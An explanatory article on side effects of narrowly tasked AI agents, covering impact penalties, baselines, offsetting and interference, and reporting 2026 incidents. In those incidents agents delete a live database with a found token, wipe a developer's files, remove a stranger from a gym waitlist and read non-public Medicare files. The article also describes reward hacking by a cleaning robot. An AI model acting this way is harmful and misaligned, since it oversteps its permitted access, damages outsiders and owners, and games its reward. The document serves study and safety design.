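# Side effects of an AI agent with a narrow task: defining "no effect outside the task"

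## What a side effect is and why a task description leaves it out

An AI agent is a system that takes actions in an environment to complete a task, such as a robot in a building or a program working on someone's files. In AI safety, a side effect is a change that the agent causes and that its task did not require, such as the furniture a robot scratches while crossing a room or the files a program needlessly deletes while removing a virus. Researchers want to prevent harmful side effects without having to list each one in advance. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, asked how an agent should resolve a conflict between its goals and the need to avoid harm. The modern statement of the problem comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of ways machine-learning systems might cause accidents.

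### The vase and the omelette

Suppose a designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the direct path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, Amodei and colleagues expect it to knock the vase over, because going round takes longer. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) present a version of this case alongside another, in which an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette.

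A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room and a cook who breaks eggs to make an omelette both do something irreversible, so a rule against irreversible change would treat them alike. But the cook has to break the eggs, whereas the robot could cross the room without breaking the vase. Victoria Krakovna, interviewed on the podcast AXRP, defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for the agent's objective.

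To apply that definition, someone must first decide what the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues describe the task in the vase case as getting from one point to another "as quickly as possible". Read literally, that objective requires breaking the vase, since the shortest path runs through it. People call the breakage unnecessary because they assume that a vase matters more than a second or two, but the instruction doesn't include that assumption. Similarly, the omelette task plainly permits breaking eggs, but whether it permits using the last eggs in the house depends on whether anyone else was counting on them for breakfast.

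Krakovna told AXRP that a measure of impact that is both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible. One example, which she credits to Stuart Armstrong, is a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not mind if the bucket held ordinary water, but they may mind a great deal if it held some special water, even though the splash looks the same.

### The basic terms

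Most formal work on side effects uses the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback. Reinforcement learning divides time into steps, numbered *t*.

- A state is a full description of the agent's surroundings at one moment: sₜ.
- An action is what the agent does in one step: aₜ.
- The reward is the number the agent receives at each step, and training pushes the agent to make the total as large as possible over time: r(sₜ, aₜ).
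- A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action in each state, usually written as a probability for every action: π(aₜ | sₜ).
- The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one step, as if someone had switched the agent off for that step: aⁿᵒᵒᵖ.

For the box robot, the state records where the box and the robot are and whether the vase is whole. The designer's reward depends on the position of the box and is the same whether the vase is whole or broken.

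### Why designers write only the task

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) divide the reward a designer intends into two components. Rᵗᵃˢᵏ concerns the task, and Rᵉⁿᵛ concerns how the agent should behave in its environment whatever the task. Designers find the task component comparatively easy to specify, because they are building the agent for that task and the relevant considerations come to mind. But the environment component would have to cover everything else that could go wrong.

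The list of possible side effects has no natural end. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, lists broken vases, scratched furniture and collisions with people, then ends with "etc." A designer who foresees the broken vase can add a penalty for it. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the same robot might short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that it may not be possible to name every such disruption.

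Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people easily overlook these preferences because the world already satisfies them. Nobody thinks to ask for an unbroken vase when the vase is already unbroken. More diligence would therefore help only up to a point, since people are most likely to leave out the conditions that have never failed.

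Researchers in logic-based AI had met a similar difficulty decades earlier. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the frame problem, which is how to describe what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules. Under one rule, painting an object gives it a colour, and under the other, moving an object gives it a position. Someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. Any person would conclude that a blue object is now in the garden, but the two rules support only the conclusion that the object is in the garden, because neither rules out that moving it changed its colour.

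To close the gap, the programmer must add frame axioms, which state what each action leaves unchanged. For example, moving an object preserves its colour, and painting it preserves its position. With M actions and N properties, the programmer needs almost M × N of these axioms. *The Frame Problem Today*, a later abstract (1987), describes the task as avoiding the need to state all the facts that an action does not change. It calls facts that can vary over time "fluents".

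Logicians eventually found workable answers by formalising a default, the common sense law of inertia, under which an action leaves a property as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved. The solution does not carry over to rewards, because the law of inertia helps a program predict what will stay the same, and the designer of a reward has to specify what *should*. A robot may predict that the vase will break and still walk through it, because the prediction does not change the reward.

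The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a further objection to the law of inertia. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so turning off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. The belief that most actions leave most things unchanged holds only for a sensible list of properties, and logic alone does not determine which properties belong on that list. Amodei and colleagues give an everyday example, in which a room with a spinning fan is either constant or constantly changing, depending on how a designer represents the state. An instruction to leave everything else as it was also depends on which properties count and how the state is represented.

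### What an optimiser does with the gap

Optimisation makes the omission more serious because it leads to systematic damage rather than occasional accidents. Changing a variable that is absent from the reward doesn't lower the reward, so the box robot loses nothing by breaking the vase and gains something by arriving sooner. The policy with the highest reward breaks the vase, however little time this saves. Amodei and colleagues warn of major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" on the task. Russell (2014) had described the general pattern two years earlier in *Of myths and moonshine*. If the objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimising system will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those variables may be something people care about.

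Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved this for a simple model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The model world has several attributes, and a person values more of each. A shared constraint makes the attributes compete, so that at the limit of what is feasible, more of one means less of another. The agent's reward covers only some of them. If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward does cover, and score higher, so the optimisation would not yet have settled.

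Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that a minimum need not be a disaster, and they give the condition under which it becomes one in their second theorem. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the incomplete reward eventually brings the person down to that level or below it if a missing attribute can fall far enough. This is guaranteed exactly when, for every level, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can increase or decrease without limit while the person stays that well off.

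Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worked example is a system that recommends content. The person's utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers reward revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than community well-being. Utility rises at first, then levels off and drops, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern for every choice of two attributes. The highest possible utility is 20, with each attribute at 5. The reward on two attributes peaks when each of them is about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which gives a utility of about 14.1.

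This result depends heavily on the competition between attributes. The box robot's reward omits both the vase in its path and a vase in the next room, but the second vase survives because breaking it frees nothing that the robot can use. The theorems concern goods that obstruct the task or share a resource with it, and they assume that the agent keeps optimising without limit.

One might hope to escape by giving the agent a modest target. An essay on the AI Alignment Forum, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, concedes that Russell's claim is not obvious for such targets. A system that maximises its output of widgets gains from taking over the industry, while one that aims at exactly 15 widgets seems to have no use for that. But suppose the designer writes the reward as −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, and chance events disturb production. The expected reward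 is then

−var(v) − (E(v) − 15)².

An ordinary production plan with the right average brings the second term to zero. The first term keeps improving as the variance shrinks, and shrinking it to almost nothing might involve excess capacity or control of the supply chain. The objective therefore still favors an extreme value, but of the output's variance instead of the output itself. How far a real agent would reduce the variance depends on its abilities and the resources required, which the algebra doesn't specify.

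### Whether side effects are bad on average

Amodei and colleagues argue that an agent that assigns no value to its surroundings usually won't improve them by accident. The status quo may reflect human preferences, and side effects tend to push the environment away from it, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

Shah and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a fragile vase in the middle, where Alice has already been moving about. Relatively few ways of acting in that room would leave the vase intact. Since it is intact, Alice probably took care to avoid it, so the state of the room is evidence of what she wants. Krakovna said on AXRP that side effects matter because people will want to do other things in the same place afterwards, such as putting flowers in the vase for a dinner party. If the environment were never going to be used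 again, losing the vase would not matter.

The argument is weaker when the present state is poor or will not last without help. A robot that shuts off an overflowing tap on its way to fetch a cup has caused a side effect under the definition above, but hardly anyone would object. Amodei and colleagues write that if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it.

Shah and colleagues built a test with this structure. A toy train stops after ten steps unless it receives a fresh battery. Alice wants the train to keep running and the robot to stand at a purple door, but in the harder variant the reward depends only on the robot standing at the door. A robot that follows this reward lets the train stop. Shah and colleagues tried two penalties on change, and neither kept the train running, because both counted delivering a battery as a side effect. In the easier variant the reward also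 depends on the train running, and the penalised robots succeeded only when the penalty was small. Lindner and colleagues give a starker example, in which an agent is driving a car on a highway and the car will probably crash if the agent does nothing.

The 2016 argument by Amodei and colleagues supports a presumption against change, which is stronger in a tidy living room than in a moving car. The argument gives no reason to think that every change is harmful, and they did not claim that it does.

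### Training accidents and gamed rewards

Amodei and colleagues use an office-cleaning robot to distinguish side effects from other kinds of accident. If the robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster, that is a side effect. If its designers reward it for an office free of messes and it disables its own vision so that it finds none, that is reward hacking, and the office may be otherwise undisturbed. Reward hacking here comes from a fault in how the reward measures the task itself (Rᵗᵃˢᵏ), whereas the broken vase comes from a gap in Rᵉⁿᵛ.

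Accidents during training have a different cause. A robot that is still experimenting with ways to mop may push a wet mop into an electrical outlet because it has not yet learned what outlets do, even if its designers wrote a flawless reward. Researchers call this problem safe exploration. Lindner and colleagues propose distinguishing such cases from faults in the reward by considering an oracle that finds the best possible policy for the reward as written. Any harm this policy would still cause comes from the reward, and the rest comes from the learning process.

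The oracle does not separate side effects from gaming, since a perfect optimiser would produce both. Researchers also use the terms differently. Lindner and colleagues count an agent's exploiting a flaw in a video game as a side effect, whereas Amodei and colleagues would call this reward hacking.

### The general form of a remedy

If nobody can write out Rᵉⁿᵛ in full, a designer can try to approximate it by charging the agent for change as such. A flat prohibition is too rigid. Krakovna and colleagues note that a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette, no matter how high the reward for making it. They subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step instead:

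r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, and s′ is the baseline, the state the designer compares with the actual one, such as the world as it was at the start or as it would be if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure, d, measures how far apart the two states are. The penalty weight, β, sets how much reward the agent loses for that distance; Lindner and colleagues write it as λ. The baseline and the deviation measure together form an impact measure.

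Krakovna and colleagues intend the penalty, suitably weighted, to be larger than the small gain from walking through the vase but smaller than the large reward for the omelette. The penalty applies to both intended and unintended changes, so the task reward has to separate them. Lindner and colleagues describe a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation to Rᵉⁿᵛ. It would penalize the robot for shutting off the overflowing tap as well as for breaking the vase, unless someone designs d to account for which changes people mind.

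## How effects escape a narrow task and why they go unnoticed

To penalize an agent for the changes it causes, a designer has to know where those changes are likely to occur. The box robot could damage only the objects in its room. A language-model agent with access to the internet, a user's accounts and a company's servers can affect people its user has never met. Users, companies and governments reported several such cases in 2026, though some of the reports rest on one person's account and lack independent confirmation. The cases illustrate how an agent's effects can spread beyond its task, but only controlled tests can measure how often this happens.

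### Routes out of the task

An agent may use resources that it shares with other people, such as storage, money, network bandwidth or places in a queue. An Australian man named Andrew was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its own. He was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System, Books Slot And Removes User*, which retells a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, the agent removed another customer from the list, then told Andrew it could not put them back.

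This account rests on Andrew's report. The company behind the booking software told ABC that it did not discuss specific security matters, and the summary by ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber-security agency, relies on ABC's story. If the account is accurate, the side effect was very close to the goal. Andrew could rise on the list only if someone ahead of him dropped out or moved down, so his request made sense only with the unstated limit that he would rise by means the gym allowed.

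Effects can also escape through credentials, because a password or access token often gives access to more than the task needs. PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage their bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent found a token that the company had created for managing web domains and used it to delete the live database. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

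Crane wrote while the data was still missing. Railway, which hosted the database, has since recovered it, according to Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the agent deleted the database with a token it found on the user's machine, but they disagree about whether Crane could have avoided the risk. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process of creating one did not make the choice obvious. Apart from a login scheme for outside applications, the narrower options he lists limit which workspace, project or environment a token can reach, but not what it can do there. A token for managing a live system's domains might therefore still have allowed someone to delete the system's data.

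An agent can also alter an object without accounting for what depends on it. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a mirror, or second copy, of a project he was still working on. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a clean-up script that protected some linked folders but not the folders nested below them. The script deleted 55,550 files. The developer recovered 7,332 from an older copy and lost the other 48,218. He could not restore them from the project's version history because the script had damaged the folders that held it. These figures come only from the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

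An agent can cause this kind of loss without deleting anything itself. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a post on Railway's help forum, a user reports asking an agent to install a new tool alongside a live application. By the user's account, the agent created a separate database for the tool but entered the live database in the tool's settings, which overwrote the live data.

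Other people's plans are harder to see than files. An organisation that publishes some records and withholds others has a plan for who may read what, and an agent can upset that plan without destroying anything. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament and quotes the email in which OpenAI notified the government. The company wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

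Most of the burden fell on Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Its staff spent days confirming the weakness and securing the portal, and the government set up a taskforce. The minister responsible asked for the data to be moved to a newer platform, according to an earlier report, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". That may be fair for the information itself, which OpenAI described as aggregate statistics and internal file names. But a measure that counts only lost or altered data would include little more than the test file and leave out the work of responding.

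Some changes outlast the task, such as a standing rule or a scheduled job that keeps running unwatched. The Indian newspaper Mint reported that Muse, Meta's agent, accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb had earlier chosen "Always" when Muse asked for a permission, but he had expected it to keep asking him about offers. Meta denied any breach of its privacy controls and said it would make the prompt clearer. Robb set this rule himself, but an agent leaves a similar rule behind when it creates a nightly job to delete old files. Agents can also leave lasting changes on outsiders' sites. Researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

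None of these accounts requires an agent that wants to do harm. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, cautioned the news agency Anadolu against treating every such incident as evidence of "rogue AI". The security expert Bruce Schneier, who takes the incidents more seriously, told Anadolu that agents can misread the context and then do the wrong thing.

### Types of side effect

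*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) is a survey that focuses on the role of missing knowledge. It covers undesired effects that appear when an agent operates in the open world, in conditions its designers did not fully describe, and classifies them by seven properties.

| Property | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
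| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A self-driving car that splashes pedestrians is a significant nuisance; one that misses a construction worker's hand signals is a safety-critical failure |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Someone can repaint a marked wall, but nobody can undo the breaking of a vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | A car cannot avoid puddles if every road to its destination has them |
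| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot that dirties rugs by pushing a box over them does so often where rugs cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot that slips may scratch the wall on only 20% of its slips |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot may have no sensor that registers the scratch |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Dirtying a rug does not stop a robot from delivering its box |

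Saisubramanian and colleagues suspect that many side effects are bad enough to need attention but not bad enough for a company to withdraw the product. They argue that these effects occur more often than catastrophes but receive less attention.

Reversibility depends on who is available to help. A mark on a wall counts as reversible even if the robot that made it cannot paint, because someone else can. The PocketOS deletion seemed permanent to Crane for more than 30 hours, until Railway recovered the data. The gym could presumably have restored the removed customer's place, but nobody told it which customer that was. An agent that judges reversibility only by what it can undo itself would misclassify both cases, and one that counts on outside help might underestimate harm that nobody reports.

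Saisubramanian and colleagues also separate side effects from badly chosen objectives. Self-driving cars in Boston had instructions not to hit obstacles, so they stopped for seagulls standing in the street. The instruction was sound, but the cars lacked the information that they could edge forward to startle the birds, which their developers later added. The broken vase, by contrast, came from a gap in the reward. A designer therefore has to close gaps in both the objective and the agent's knowledge.

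### Why the effects stay hidden

We can't observe what would have happened without the agent, so we can't directly see which changes it caused. Sometimes there is little doubt, as when PocketOS's database was emptied and nothing else was about to delete it. But people often drop off waiting lists, and the gym's list would look the same whether a member had dropped out or an agent had removed them. Comparing the world before and after the task doesn't isolate the agent's effects either. On a busy server, free space rises and falls with everyone's work, so a drop during the task may have nothing to do with the agent. Identifying the agent's effects therefore requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, and there is more than one way to choose that baseline.

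Side effects are harder to estimate when they are delayed or diluted. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a system that recommends content or supports decisions may affect people's health or cognitive ability, perhaps not immediately. Delay also makes it harder for an agent to learn from complaints. By the time a complaint arrives, the agent may have taken thousands of other actions, and someone has to work out which action caused the problem.

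Other harms are spread so thinly that nobody complains. If an agent delays 10,000 users of a shared network by one second each, they lose nearly three hours in total, but none of them has much reason to report it. The cases that became public in 2026 include a database that disappeared in 9 seconds and a project that lost its files in 103 seconds. Sudden damage of this size is easy to notice, so these cases are probably a poor guide to what agents do slowly or a little at a time.

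The agent itself may have no way to register the effect. It acts on a model of its surroundings, which may be a designer's explicit description or a pattern learned from data, and that model leaves things out. Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of side effects is often missing from it:

- Designers find it hard to identify side effects in advance.
- Companies deploy agents in settings that differ from those in which they trained and tested them. A robot vacuum cleaner's tendency to catch the hair of people lying on the floor came to light only after the product reached Asia.
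- Many side effects are violations of what a particular user wants, and preferences vary between people and cultures.

Better sensors would fill only part of this gap. A robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but lack the information that anyone minds, and will then keep scratching walls. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as a side effect.

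The PocketOS case may be an example of a missing feature. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A language model's after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence of what led to its action. But this one fits Abdelwahab's observation that people know "staging" and "production" mean different things even where Railway's interface doesn't distinguish them, while an agent often doesn't. If the agent's model lacked this distinction, a general instruction to avoid destructive actions in production would not have enabled it to recognize this deletion as one.

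Designers usually test an agent by checking whether it reached its goal, which can hide side effects from the people who oversee it. This check catches the side effects in the classification above that prevent the agent from completing its task, but it misses the rest, which Saisubramanian and colleagues describe as typically difficult to identify when designing a system. If Andrew's agent had received a score for moving him up the waiting list, the score would have been the same whether another customer had left voluntarily or the agent had removed them. In the Medicare case, OpenAI said its models were trying to look up answers to questions about Australia. Scoring only the answer gives the same credit for a figure from a restricted file as for one from a public table.

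Training on such a score makes the agent more likely to take any shortcut that succeeds more often than the permitted route, and the designer sees only a higher score.

The people harmed are often outsiders who do not know that an agent was involved. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* notes that nobody has identified the customer who lost a place, and that nothing in the account suggests anyone told them why. That customer would probably blame a booking error. The drivers who arrived to collect their cars the morning after the PocketOS deletion found that the rental firm had no record of them, but had no way to know that a software agent two companies away had caused it.

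Services Australia, a government agency, also had no notice of the breach for nearly twelve weeks. The agent entered the Medicare portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what the company described as billions of training and evaluation runs, but OpenAI did not email the agency until 10 September. It sent the message to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why its own systems failed to detect the breach.

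Services Australia bore the harm but did not have the logs, which OpenAI held. This separation will be common wherever agents act on other people's systems. Connecting the harm to the logs becomes harder when several agents work together because, as Saisubramanian and colleagues point out, feedback about their joint result does not show which agent caused the damage.

### Drawing up what lies outside a task

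Before an agent starts work, a designer can use the routes by which effects escape and the reasons they go unnoticed as a checklist. Suppose an administrator asks an agent to free 200 gigabytes on a server that several research groups share. "Free some disk space" would let the agent delete anything, so the administrator should first name the folders it may change, such as those for temporary files and old installation packages. The remaining questions on the checklist concern everything outside those folders.

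1. Who else uses the resources that the agent will use? The other groups store files on the same disk. Compressing large files would slow down their programs, and moving files to a second disk would fill space that someone else may be counting on.
2. What do the agent's credentials open? An administrator's account can delete every group's data. An account that can write only to the named folders cannot, even if the agent misunderstands the task.
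3. What depends on each file? A large old file may be a database that a program reads every night, and a folder may be a link to another group's live project. The agent can check for links and for files in use, but it cannot find every program that will look for a file next month.
4. What are other people planning to do? A student may need a dataset for a thesis even though nobody has opened it for a year. The date on which someone last opened a file doesn't reveal this, so the agent has to ask the owner.
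5. What will remain in force when the task is over? A nightly job that deletes files more than 30 days old would free the space, then go on deleting files that nobody has reviewed.
6. Who could undo a mistake, and for how long? Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours, and the agent could similarly move files to a holding folder first. But a holding folder on the same disk frees no space until the agent empties it, and a backup on that disk may disappear along with the original.
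7. Who would notice a mistake, and could they trace it? The amount of free space would show success even if the agent had deleted the thesis data. The agent should record every file it removes and send each group its part of the list, with the name of someone who can restore the files.

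## Choosing what to compare the world with

The baseline in an impact measure determines which changes the agent is penalized for. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes the baseline's role as filtering out outcomes that the agent did not cause. If rain soaks the garden while a robot is fetching a cup, the robot should not lose reward for the wet grass. Most proposals use one of three baselines: the world as it was at the start, the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since then, or the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. All three can give an agent incentives to do things that nobody wants.

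### The world as it was at the start

The starting-state baseline is the same at every step t: s′ₜ = s₀. Some safe exploration methods use it to train an agent to remain able to return to its starting conditions. It works well when only the agent changes the world, because the agent must then have caused any difference from the starting state.

Krakovna and colleagues built Sushi, a simulated restaurant on a grid. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square by either of two equally short routes, one of which knocks the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent penalized for differences from that state has a reason to knock the dish off, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

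The same problem would arise on the shared server from the disk-clearing example. Other research groups save new files while the agent works, and an agent penalized for every difference from the original disk would lower its penalty by blocking or deleting those files.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues formally defined an incentive to interfere. An agent has this incentive if, with the task reward set to zero so that only the impact part of the score remains, some policy scores higher than doing nothing from the start.

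Their smallest example has two states. Left alone, the world moves from x₀ to x₁ and can never return, but the agent can hold it at x₀. The agent earns a bonus for staying able to reach whichever state a future task might require, and no baseline limits that bonus. Holding the world still beats doing nothing whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

where F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that the future task will require x₀ or x₁, and γ is the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99, the agent gains by holding the world still unless x₁ is at least 100 times as likely to be needed as x₀. An agent that values keeping its options open will therefore usually have a reason to interfere when the world is about to close one of them.

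### The world if the agent had done nothing

The inaction baseline changes over time. At step t, the baseline s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾ is the state the world would have reached if the agent had taken the no-op at every step. In the Sushi world, the person eats the dish in this baseline, so the agent gains nothing by saving it.

A second test world has the same kind of belt, but it carries a vase that breaks at the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off, and an episode lasts 20 steps. It should lift the vase off and then stay put. But in the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized at every remaining step. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

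To see how strong the incentive is, suppose the agent lifts the vase at step 3 and there is no discounting. The world differs from the baseline for 18 steps, from step 3 to step 20, if the agent leaves the vase safe, but for only 5 if it puts the vase back and the vase breaks at step 8.

| Charge per step | Lift the vase and leave it safe | Lift the vase, then put it back | Never touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
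| 0.1 | 48.2 | 49.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 45 | 0 |
| 4 | −22 | 30 | 0 |
| 12 | −166 | −10 | 0 |

Leaving the vase safe is never the agent's best choice. If the penalty for side effects is small, the agent rescues the vase to collect its reward and then destroys it. If the penalty is large, the agent lets the vase break without touching it. A larger reward for the rescue would not help, because the agent keeps that reward whether or not it puts the vase back afterwards.

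### The world if the agent had skipped its latest action

The stepwise inaction baseline, which Lindner and colleagues credit to Alexander Turner and his co-authors, is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing for one step, written s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾. The agent is penalized for lifting the vase at the step when it lifts it. On the next step, the vase is already off the belt in the baseline too, so leaving it there adds no penalty, and the agent has no earlier penalty to escape.

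In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so the agent never receives a penalty for the breakage.

The usual remedy is to use inaction rollouts, which simulate what would happen next. Suppose the agent has just put a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase will break two steps later.

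1. Take the actual state, in which the vase is on the belt.
2. Work out the baseline state, in which the agent did nothing on that step and the vase is still on the floor.
3. From each of these states, simulate a future in which the agent does nothing more. The vase breaks in the future that starts from the actual state and stays whole in the other.
4. Compare the two futures at every step, give later steps less weight, and add up the differences. The agent pays the total immediately.

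For the simplest deviation measure, unreachability, which scores how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, the total is

(1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · d(sₜ₊ₖ ; s′ₜ₊ₖ)

where k counts the simulated steps from zero and both states come from the rollouts. If γ is 0.99, the two comparisons made before the vase breaks carry about 2% of the weight, and the comparisons afterwards carry the other 98%. The agent therefore pays almost the full price of a broken vase when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and his co-authors used a simpler version that compares the two futures at a single later step, which ignores anything that happens after that step.

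Rollouts also simulate the agent doing nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent could jump, but the simulation would not let it prepare to land, so it would be penalized for a fall it planned to avoid. They propose simulating the agent's own policy instead. That requires a model of what every action does, whereas an inaction rollout needs only a prediction of what happens when the agent does nothing.

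### The baselines in a controlled comparison

Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines with tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table estimating the total reward from each action in each state and updates it with experience. The agent acted at random at first, did so less and less over 9,000 episodes, and then chose the actions with the highest estimates for another 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds.

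They combined each baseline with eight versions of the deviation measure. Two used unreachability, four used relative reachability (the average of how much harder each state has become to reach), and two used attainable utility (how much reward the agent could still obtain under other goals). For every combination they tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best. They measured performance by a score, hidden from the agent, that reflects what the designer really wants, with 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for interference or offsetting.

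| Baseline | Sushi: does the agent remove the dish? | Vase: does the agent put the vase back? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes with relative reachability and attainable utility; no with unreachability | No |
| Inaction from the start | No | Yes in five of the eight versions, and some of the time in a sixth |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No |

The good result for unreachability with the starting-state baseline is misleading. The agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices.

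Undiscounted relative reachability with truncation did not produce offsetting, even with the inaction baseline. "Undiscounted" means that a state counts as fully reachable if the agent can get there, however long it takes. "Truncation" means that the measure counts only losses of reachability, not gains. When the vase is safely off the belt, the agent could still put it back and let it break, so it has not lost access to any state. The penalty is zero, and the agent has nothing to offset. If the measure also counts gains, the safe vase counts as a change, because an intact vase leaves open possibilities that a broken one does not, and offsetting returns. Undiscounted unreachability avoided offsetting too. But both measures ignore every loss that the agent could later reverse. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a designer who also wants to penalize reversible changes needs the stepwise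 baseline.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on Sushi and 0.98 on Vase. The penalty itself caused the trouble in these two worlds, so they test for the harm that a safety measure can do. A separate test, which involves pushing a box, checks whether a penalty prevents ordinary side effects, and there the choice of deviation measure decided the outcome.

The failures are also stronger evidence than the successes. Krakovna and colleagues picked each weight using the hidden score, which no real designer has. A combination that failed therefore did so even at its best available weight, but one that succeeded might still fail for a designer who has to guess the weight. The researchers also gave the agent a perfect model of what happens when it does nothing.

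Krakovna and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of the baseline more directly by adding a baseline to the bonus for keeping future tasks possible. The agent interfered with the sushi once per episode without a baseline, but never with the inaction baseline. They also replaced the exact calculation with a neural network's estimate, which is more practical in larger worlds. In that version, adding the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

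### When the agent should undo its own actions

The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to offset, including some that people would want an agent to have. In an example from the same 2020 paper, an agent must open the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house, so the agent should close the door behind it.

With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because in the simulated future the agent then stands idle while the wind blows in and breaks the vase. One step later, the baseline starts with the door already open, so the vase breaks there too. Closing the door takes time and doesn't cancel the earlier penalty, so the agent leaves it open. If the deviation measure counts gains as well as losses, closing the door would even add a penalty, since it would save a vase that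 breaks in the baseline.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never left home, with the door shut and the vase whole. A broken vase would then add a penalty at every later step, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended in 2020 running the baseline from the start of the episode, although their earlier comparison had favoured the stepwise version.

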